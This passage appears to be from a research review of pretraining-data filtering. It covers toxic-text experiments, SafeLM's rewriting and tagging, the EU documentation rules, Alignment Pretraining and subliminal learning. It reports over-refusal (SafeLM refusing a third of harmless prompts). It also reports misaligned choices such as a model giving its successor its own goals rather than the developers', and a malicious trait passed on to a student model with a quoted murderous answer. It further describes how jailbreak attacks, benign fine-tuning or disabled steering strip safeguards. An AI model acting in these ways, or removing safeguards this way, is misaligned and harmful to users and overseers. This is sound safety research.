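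Labellers take on the burden of viewing disturbing material so that users see less violence, yet they had little say in how the system works. This is a reason to pay and protect them, and to ask for fewer labels. OpenAI's method of choosing images for DALL·E 2's filters reduced how much disturbing material its labellers saw. Larger classifiers can also reduce how much people have to read, though people still have to check the results.

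### Datasheets, safety reports and EU rules

Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form of documentation in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first appeared in 2018. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves. A dataset's makers explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, how they will distribute it and who will maintain it. They also state whether the data might be offensive, whether the people in it consented and whether those people can withdraw consent, and the makers of Tiny Images would have had to answer "no" to the last two before release.

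A datasheet is mostly prose, and whoever fills it in can write "unknown" or describe a filter without testing it. A data safety report adds measurements, such as the share of text at each level of harm before and after filtering. It should also give the share of harmless text that the filters removed, with separate figures for dialects and groups. ROOTS's removal rates for each language provide some of this information, but they do not show how many of the removed pages were harmless.

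The EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory. Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the websites they scraped the most text from. They also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but they don't have to give word lists, thresholds or error rates. A company could probably comply with a sentence about keywords and classifiers, and speakers of African American English couldn't learn from it how the filters affected text in their dialect.

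The Act's rules on data governance are stricter but cover fewer systems. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must check them for biases that could lead to discrimination. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses covered. After the postponement described earlier, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

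The amending law also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers need information such as ethnicity to calculate a filter's error rate for each group, but privacy law restricts the use of such data. The change lets more developers calculate these rates, but they do not have to include the results in the public summary.

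## Adding and removing toxic text in pretraining experiments

The most direct way to learn how harmful text affects a model is to train otherwise identical models with and without it. BigScience did not do this for BLOOM, but several teams have done it with smaller models. Their results seem to favour filtering in some cases and keeping toxic text in others, largely because the teams measured different things.

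### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. To study toxicity, they scored documents with Perspective and deleted those above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 (removing only the most toxic) to 0.3. They filtered both a version of C4 without the blocklist applied and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, code and web pages. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which deleted the *least* toxic documents so that toxic ones made up a larger share.

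They gave each model prompts likely to provoke abuse and measured how often Perspective scored the continuation as toxic. They also trained each model further on labelled examples of hateful and harmless text and checked how well it classified new examples. Finally, they tested each model on questions about unrelated subjects. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
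|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (deletes scores below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Deletes scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, with a comparatively small average loss in the model's ability to recognize toxic text. The loss was much larger on difficult material. On two of the four recognition tests the score fell by less than 2 points, while on the hardest, which people had written to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. A model used to moderate a forum needs to do well on this kind of text.

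C4's blocklist reduced toxic output by 25.6%, about as much as a Perspective threshold of 0.7, but it deleted 21% of the data, while the threshold deleted 14%. This is another reason to prefer a classifier to a word list, although the comparison favored Perspective because it both filtered the data and scored the output. A model could score well by avoiding words that Perspective rates as toxic while still expressing prejudice politely.

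The drop in question-answering performance is harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it may be due to the smaller amount of data, but they did not test this by training a model on C4 with the same amount deleted at random. The kind of text removed probably matters too, because question answering improved when the inverse filter removed data.

Quality filters, by contrast, raised both recognition of toxic text and toxic output. In the Pile, books scored high for quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual content, so a filter that favours polished prose keeps a lot of toxic text. Removing the books, about 7% of the data, reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%.

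Longpre and colleagues concluded that no single filter suits every purpose. They suggested that during pretraining, developers prioritize the model's ability to recognize toxic text, since later training can reduce toxic output. Their experiments did not test whether models pretrained on more abusive text are also easier to correct.

### Entangled features

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding toxic text to pretraining data. Their argument starts from how a model represents concepts. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations. A model usually has more concepts (or "features") to represent than its activations have dimensions, so some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

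Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1. The entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Entanglement matters for steering, which changes a model's output by pushing its activations along a chosen direction. If the directions for toxicity and religion have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the direction for religion. With an overlap of 0.2, this side effect is a quarter as large.

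To see how the amount of data affects entanglement, they trained a tiny network on artificial sequences with 12 features but gave it only four dimensions. At least two of the features must then have an overlap of

$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}}\approx 0.43$$

or more. In practice the average entanglement was about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added more examples. If toxicity behaves the same way in a language model, filtering out nearly all toxic text would leave the model with a poorly separated concept of toxicity, which would be hard to suppress without damaging something else.

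### Pretraining on 4chan

Li and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter models with the OLMo design. Every model was trained on the same amount of C4, which served as clean text. The researchers added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content, so that the posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained two models for each mixture. The added posts had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, models trained on equal amounts of text scored 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%.

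The team used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to examine what the models had learned. If a probe can separate toxic from harmless text, the activations contain that distinction in a form that steering can use. The texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups, with toxicity ratings from people. The team trained a separate probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words.

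On average, the probes were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on C4 alone (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with very high probe accuracy. These heads matter more than the average because the team's steering method changes only the 30 best heads.

In the main experiment, the models continued 3,000 ToxiGen prompts, and the researchers used Perspective to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. They compared several ways of reducing toxicity, including supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach it which is better. They also measured the loss, or average training penalty, on ordinary web text. A higher loss means the model predicts language less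 well.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
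| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With weak steering, its toxicity fell to 16.3, while the clean model's fell only to 36.3. The benefit depended heavily on the method. The 4chan model scored less than 2 points below the clean one after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points below it after preference training.

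Strong steering nearly eliminated the 4chan model's toxic output but made it much worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which is a rise in perplexity ($e^{\text{loss}}$) from about 14 to 25, as if the model were choosing among 25 equally likely words each time instead of 14. The fairest comparison is therefore between treatments that do similar damage. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88), but the 4chan model was far less toxic, scoring 8.2 compared with 19.8. This advantage disappeared on a second set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, where the same two models scored 14.3 and 13.3.

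Steered models were least toxic when 4chan supplied 10% of the data. Above that share, their toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Better-separated features cannot fully explain these results, because probing found a clearer concept of toxicity even in the 25% model, which was harder to steer than the 10% one. One possible reason is that a model trained on more abuse also has a stronger tendency to produce it, which steering must overcome.

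Li and colleagues also tested the models against an automated attack, which searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Under attack, the clean model complied with 80% of requests and the 4chan model with 82%. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The test used only 200 requests, so the gap between the steered models could be due to chance. Strong steering also degraded the 4chan model more, and a model that writes less coherently may fail to produce a usable harmful answer for that reason alone.

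These experiments provide good evidence that some exposure to abuse can make a small model easier to steer, but weaker evidence against filtering as developers usually practise it. The clean models were trained on C4, an unusually strict baseline because of its blocklist. An ordinary web crawl may already contain enough abuse for a model to form the concept without added 4chan text. Li and colleagues say that 25% is far too much and that developers should find the right amount by experiment.

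Developers who publish their models face another risk. Steering happens while the model runs and does not change its parameters, so anyone who downloads the model can turn the steering off and get the version that scores 49.5. Preference training does change the parameters, but Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training, even on harmless data, largely removed such safeguards.

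### Deleting toxic sentences and stereotypes

A model can avoid abusive language and still be biased toward stereotypes. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) tested whether toxic text contributes to this bias. The study used a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. The training text includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Training takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a widely used model that predicts missing words. This made it practical to retrain the model for every change to the data.

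Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences in this corpus as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of the flagged sentences and found that the vast majority were toxic, and some contained racist slurs. They deleted all the flagged sentences and trained a new model. It scored significantly lower on bias, measured as an average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but also slightly lower on grammar and basic knowledge.

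The fall in bias could have been a side effect of making the model worse. Across 16 standard language models, Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between ability and measured bias, because a model needs some command of language to prefer a stereotype. To test this, they trained another model after deleting an equal number of harmless sentences. Its ability declined by the same amount, but its bias did not fall as much. This comparison, which the 2023 experiments lacked, is good evidence that the toxic content itself contributed to the stereotypes. Rewriting the toxic sentences with a language model instead of deleting them reduced bias only slightly.

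Besides toxic text, another source of bias was that male terms were twice as common as female ones in the corpus. When the researchers added a copy of every gendered sentence with the gender switched, the corpus grew by about 59% and the model's bias no longer rose steadily during training. Duplicating the same number of random sentences had only a small effect on bias.

The results come from a very small model that fills in missing words, so they may not apply to a large chatbot. Trhlik and colleagues show the effect of deletion in graphs without giving exact figures. They repeated the gender-swapping experiment from different random starting points and got consistent results, but they do not report repeating the deletion experiment. They present such small models as a way to find promising methods using little compute, though researchers still need to check those methods on larger models.

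### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has had its clearest success with specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents that might teach a model about biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A blocklist flagged documents that contained at least two of its technical terms, about 8% of the main corpus. In one version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the last phase of training and returned the harmless ones, which cut deletions in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. They estimate that running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training, so two-stage filtering is practical even on a large corpus.

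The filtered models knew much less about the target subject than the unfiltered model and did about as well on unrelated tests. They still largely lacked this knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of text about the subject. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, whereas filtering remained effective for up to 10,000. But filtering did not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt, and every defence the researchers tested failed against an attack that combined this with further training.

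O'Brien and colleagues did not find the same durability in models from SafeLM, another project, which had filtered its data for toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. To explain the difference, the researchers distinguish knowledge from propensity. Knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small subset of documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot easily work out the facts. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests, does not depend on rare facts. A model can form an insult from words it has seen in novels, news reports and arguments.

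Research on medical knowledge supports this distinction. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases within documents. Filtering was more effective for larger models. For the largest, removing words and phrases had the same effect on medical text as cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000.

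Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to know a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical words refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

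This is compatible with the finding that filtered models are worse at recognising toxicity, because the tasks differ. To refuse a medical question, a model only has to notice unfamiliar words. Toxic text often consists of familiar words used in a harmful way, so a model needs to have seen examples of that use to recognise the toxicity. The same reasoning implies that filtering out knowledge has a limit. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

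### Large models and unfiltered data

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) challenges filtering over its effect on models' general ability. It compares training on random samples of Common Crawl with training on five filtered versions of them. The filters removed pages that were not in English, were repetitive or seemed low-quality, and the strictest kept only 2.1% of the text.

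For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the filtered versions remained better than the unfiltered sample however long training continued. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. Adding junk pages, with their words in random order, improved the 330-million-parameter model in every test except the one with eight times as much junk as ordinary text. In that test, the model was still improving when training stopped. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad data separately from good data, whereas in a small model the two interfere.

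These samples contained at most 10 billion tokens. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered data would start to give better results than training on a standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ calculations, roughly 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest training runs. They expect filtering to remain important whenever computing power is limited.

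Their results provide very little evidence about social harm. None of the five filters targeted abuse, and the researchers measured how well models predicted text and answered standard questions, without testing for toxicity or stereotypes. One of the three collections they used to measure prediction was C4, whose makers had removed pages with offensive words. A model could therefore score very well and still write fluent abuse when prompted.

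Mohri and colleagues expect models to learn falsehoods if the data repeat them often enough, but they argue that this is rare in Common Crawl. When they checked four academic subjects, documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least twelve to one. This explanation gives a reason for caution about prejudice, because fair text may not outnumber prejudiced text. The captions in LAION and the sentences about occupations in Dolma both leaned towards stereotypes, so adding more of the same data would probably reinforce the skew.

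### Which results conflict

The toxicity experiments by Longpre and colleagues and by Li and colleagues largely agree. Both found that models trained on more abusive text produced more of it and were better at recognising it. Their results appear to conflict because some were measured before an attempt to correct the models' output and others after.

The results from the 4chan and small-model experiments are also compatible, because they measured different things. The 4chan experiments measured abusive language in text that models wrote, while the small-model experiments measured which of several statements a model assigned a higher probability. Li and colleagues did not test for stereotypes, and Trhlik and colleagues did not apply post-training to the models whose toxic text they had deleted. Until someone tests a steered 4chan model for stereotypes, it remains possible that the extra data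 makes a model both less abusive and more prejudiced.

Studies disagree about whether quality filters help. Longpre and colleagues found that removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4 improved question answering by 2.5%, and that even removing more than half of the data helped slightly. Mohri and colleagues found that sufficiently large models did best with no filter. The most likely explanation is the amount of training, because filtered data also did better in Mohri and colleagues' experiments when computing power was limited. The studies also started from different data, since C4 had already been cleaned of much of the junk in a raw crawl.

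The difference between knowledge and propensity is still a hypothesis. It fits the results so far, but the successful experiments covered only biology and medicine, and the experiments on toxicity mostly used much smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did. A fairer test would filter both kinds of text from the same corpus, train models of the same size and attack them in the same way.

For now, the case for filtering is strongest when the target is specialised dangerous knowledge, or when a developer plans to publish a base model that others can use without safeguards. A developer who controls the finished system has more reason to keep some abusive text, particularly if the model will moderate content. That developer still has to test for stereotypes separately, because a low toxicity score does not rule them out.

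## Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it: SafeLM

Deleting abusive text from training data also removes facts and examples that teach a model to recognise abuse, but keeping it makes the model write more abusive text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems when training SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They first had another model rewrite harmful web pages, so that SafeLM would learn about subjects such as lynching and fraud from text that explains the harm.

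### Scoring the documents

SafeLM's training data is based on the corpus of SmolLM2, an open model of the same size. That corpus combines educational web pages with mathematics, programming discussions and synthetic textbooks. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and gave a short reason for each score.

The team scored the whole corpus with two classifiers. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model given the same scoring instructions as GPT-4o-mini. The other was a much smaller model that converts a page into a vector and predicts the score from it. Harmful pages are rare in ordinary web text, so the team added 9,000 toxic examples from 4chan and two research datasets to the smaller model's training data and gave harmful examples extra weight.

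Each document received the higher of the two scores, which favours recall. If each classifier caught 80% of harmful pages and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). But two classifiers that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless pages could together flag up to 10%. These false alarms do less damage than they did in C4, because a wrongly flagged page is usually rewritten instead of deleted.

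In a trial, Llama 3.1 8B mistakenly gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The article opened with a joke about the sun. Llama models often gave scores of 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers scored 0, and the team chose Qwen for the final scoring. The team judged the classifiers mainly by their agreement with GPT-4o-mini. This test cannot reveal prejudices that the classifiers share with GPT-4o-mini, such as a tendency to rate a dialect as harmful.

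### Rewriting a lynching postcard

Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, using 12 different prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The instructions required it to put a warning or some context before any sensitive idea, explain why the idea is sensitive, and make each sentence safe to read on its own. This produced about 100 billion tokens of new text.

One of the original pages describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which shows two of the three Black victims still hanging and the third on the ground. Such postcards were popular souvenirs, according to the page. The rest is website clutter, such as an invitation to post a comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were "a very painful part of our history", connected to racism and a lack of respect for people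 who are different.

Unlike the original caption, the new text condemns the killings. But the passage Maini and colleagues print omits the town, the year, the victims' race and the trade in souvenirs, though some of these may appear later in the conversation. It also adds that the victims were hanging from trees. For a history student, the original caption is the better source. A rewriter that softens every sentence can hide who did what to whom, which is itself a representational harm.

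Maini and colleagues argue that rewriting preserves facts, but the evidence is mixed. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, a model trained on the raw data scored 35.2%, one trained only on the safest documents scored 34.6%, and adding the rewritten pages lowered this to 33.0%. But in a later study by some of the same researchers, models scored 12.7% when trained with rewritten and other safety data from the start, and 6.0% when trained on safe documents alone.

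### Refusals, moral lessons and a warning tag

The team judged pages with scores of 4 and 5 too harmful for this treatment, so it had a model turn each one into a conversation in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses, explains why and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. To add variety, the team often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher". The team then used Llama to convert these conversations into articles about the ethics of the request, in the style of an educational website.

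The last step marks harmful text without rewriting it. The team inserted a special tag at random points only in documents scored as unsafe, so that tags made up about 5% of the text. The model learns to predict the tag like any other word, so it assigns the tag a high probability when a passage is becoming harmful.

A procedure called SafeBeam uses this probability while the model writes. It keeps several possible continuations, extends each by one token and checks how likely the tag would be to come next. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most fluent of the rest. If four continuations have tag probabilities of 30%, 12%, 3% and 1%, SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most fluent. Because it only compares continuations with each other, it discards half of them even when all are harmless, and harmful text can still get through when all are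 harmful.

### Attack success after harmless fine-tuning

To measure the effect of each step, Maini and colleagues trained versions of the model with progressively more of these data. They then gave each version the same post-training and fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning, which is the share of harmful test requests the model complied with. The last column shows the average score on nine tests of general ability.

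| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest documents only (score 0) | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | – |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Tags and SafeBeam added | about 8% | – |

Training on only the safest documents made the model *more* likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think this is because it had never seen harmful material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it, which fits the finding that models trained without toxic text are worse at recognising it. Each later step made the model less likely to comply, with almost no change in general ability.

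The steps came in a fixed order, so the table does not show what each would achieve alone. The moral lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points in a model already trained on the refusals they were based on. The refusals also resemble the test, since both involve harmful requests to an assistant. That may explain why they helped more than the rewritten pages, which lowered the rate by only 5.2 points compared with the raw data.

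The largest single drop in attack success rate comes from SafeBeam, but anyone who downloads SafeLM can generate text without it, just as they could switch off the steering in the 4chan experiments. A low attack success rate also means only that a model refuses harmful requests. The model could still prefer stereotypes, and in the BabyLM experiments, rewriting toxic sentences reduced that preference only slightly.

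### Why every version looked safe before the mathematics

Immediately after pretraining, the models differed greatly. The standard one completed 44% of harmful prompts, and the one with all the safety data completed 11%. Post-training then hid the difference. About a tenth of the post-training examples taught the models to refuse, and afterwards, according to Maini and colleagues, every version had an attack success rate near zero. (They also say that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled after the mathematics, which implies that it started at about 10%.)

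A model can pass such a test because it has a general tendency to avoid harmful text, or because it has learned only to begin its answer with a refusal when a request looks like the ones in post-training. Earlier research that Maini and colleagues cite found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. If those words are a refusal, the rest is usually harmless, so the test can't show which kind of model produced the answer.

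The models behave differently after fine-tuning on mathematics. Every example rewards the model for answering the question directly, so its habit of opening with a refusal weakens. The model then falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which for the standard model included continuing harmful text as it would appear on the web.

The timing of the tags supports this explanation. When Maini and colleagues added them only in post-training, attacks on the fine-tuned model succeeded about 30% of the time, nearly four times the rate with tags added in pretraining. A company that fine-tunes an open model for a harmless purpose may therefore remove the model's safeguards without noticing, unless it repeats the safety tests afterwards.

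### Outside tests of SafeLM

As described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues found that SafeLM did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6–17.2% for their own models. When they replaced SafeLM's post-training with their own, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded. Some of SafeLM's resistance to attack therefore seems to come from refusing almost anything that looks risky. Maini and colleagues had not seen this problem in their own test, which used 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

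Minder and colleagues also tried keeping the text of each harmful page and inserting a short first-person comment that judged the preceding text against a written set of values. They used SafeLM's classifier to find the harmful pages, which made up 5.5% of the text, and commented on an equal amount of harmless text so that the model would not associate the commentator only with harm. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training data. This method produces far less new text than SafeLM's rewriting and leaves the original facts intact.

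Models trained with these comments resisted attacks better than ordinary models, but the benefit was easily lost. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Including the comments from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% for every model, including those with no safety data in pretraining. A company that wants to keep its model safe can add such examples with little effort, but this doesn't stop a user who wants to remove the safeguards.

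### When to introduce safety data

SafeLM's training included safety data from the beginning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, January 2026), most of the same team tested other starting points. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Three models were given the rewritten pages, refusals and tags starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and only safe documents before that. A fourth was given only safe documents throughout.

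The best starting point depended on how the model generated its text. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest, and the model trained only on safe documents was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked better, probably because the procedure relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, and the model then has all of training to learn it.

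Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety, but they did not test this. Models that start training on safety data later also get less of it in total. This cannot fully explain the results, because the models trained on the most safety data were not consistently the safest.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

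The methods so far change the training text about people, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the text about AI. Web text contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. When a developer later tells a model trained on this text that it is an AI assistant, the model may predict that it will behave like those systems, much as it predicts that a nurse will be a woman.

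The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web data. Another was trained on the same data after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, which appeared in about 9% of documents. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic news articles, stories and research papers that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations. These made up about 1% of the total.

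They then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and must choose whether to give it the developers' goals or its own. An answer counts as misaligned if it goes against what the developers intend. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the team held back the other 1,503 to check whether the effect extended to new situations.

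| Text about AI | Misaligned answers, covered situations | Misaligned answers, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Removal still helped, whereas training SafeLM on only the safest documents made it comply with harmful requests more often. These results are compatible because the tests differ. A model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it. The questions about AI, however, describe both actions in full, so a model with no particular expectations about AI can still choose the better one.

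The difference persisted after post-training. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on ordinary data gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this stage, a result similar to that of the 4chan models, which were easier to correct.

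Tice and colleagues also found that the documents could be added late in training. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of training left 15.2% of answers misaligned after post-training, compared with 13.2% when ten times as many were spread throughout. Developers could therefore apply the method to a base model they already have. Minder and colleagues, however, found that adding their comments only at the end improved the models' resistance to attacks but not their choices in moral dilemmas.

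The method lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, and by more on some tests. The model trained on good examples throughout scored 74% on a set of easy science questions, down from 85%. The method also failed to prevent a known problem in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. None of the questions measured abuse or prejudice towards people, so it is unclear whether adding good examples would work as well against racism as it did here.

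### Traits that pass from one model to another

All these methods rely on model-written text, which is now used well beyond safety research. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes rewritten documents as "a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora". If the rewriting model is biased, thousands of rewritten pages may carry that bias. A curator can look for the model's visible habits, such as the evasive tone of the postcard dialogue, but research on subliminal learning suggests that readers could not detect others in the text.

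The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers give a model, called the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls.
2. The teacher produces data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers.
3. The researchers filter out anything that might refer to the trait.
4. They train a second copy of the original model, called the student, to produce the same lists.
5. They ask the student questions that would reveal the trait.

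The students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to a later paper by Gisler and colleagues. The researchers repeated the experiment with teachers that gave malicious answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. One such answer was "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep" (Hughes, 2026), although the training data had contained no reference to violence. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

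Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filtered data might still have contained meaningful references to the traits. The researchers think this is possible but unlikely. Alex Cloud, who co-wrote the study, said that even the model that wrote the numbers could do no better than chance at telling which ones came from a teacher with the trait. Live Science reports that using another language model to inspect the data did not work either.

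The effect appeared only when teacher and student were very similar, such as two versions of the same base model. This is the best evidence against a hidden reference, because if the numbers had contained a meaningful clue about owls, an unrelated model should have been able to learn from it too.

### Why the models have to be related

The theoretical explanation relies on a model using the same parameters for many tasks. If a teacher and a student start with identical parameters and the teacher then learns to prefer owls, its parameters shift slightly, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. To imitate those numbers, the student has to shift its own parameters, and the shift that works tends to be in the same direction as the teacher's.

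*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no purpose. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs when both receive random noise. It never sees a digit during training, yet it recognises digits much better than chance.

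Let $g$ be the direction in which changing the digit outputs would most increase the error, and let the matrix $M$ describe how strongly the digit outputs and the extra outputs depend on the same parameters. If teacher and student start out identical and each takes one small training step, of size $\eta_T$ and $\eta$, the student's error on the digits changes by approximately

$$-\,\eta\,\eta_T\,\lVert M^{\top}g\rVert^2$$

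A squared length can't be negative, so the error falls or stays the same, even though the student has received no information about digits. If the two models start from different parameters, the square becomes a product of two unrelated matrices. That product can be positive or negative, so the student is as likely to move away from the teacher's skill as towards it. The guarantee that the error won't rise holds exactly only for one small step. Over a full training run, part of the effect remains, but other influences can outweigh it.

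In language models, the trait seems to be passed on as a single direction in the activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gave teacher models an instruction such as "You love cats" and measured the average shift it caused in their activations. Students fine-tuned on numbers the teachers wrote developed a shift in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, students no longer learned the preference. Unrelated models represent "cats" by different directions, so a student doesn't learn the preference from an unrelated teacher's numbers.

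Blank and colleagues also found that students acquired the preference only when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters, a common fine-tuning method that takes little compute. The students did not acquire it when the researchers updated all the parameters, as pretraining does.

### The risk for rewritten data

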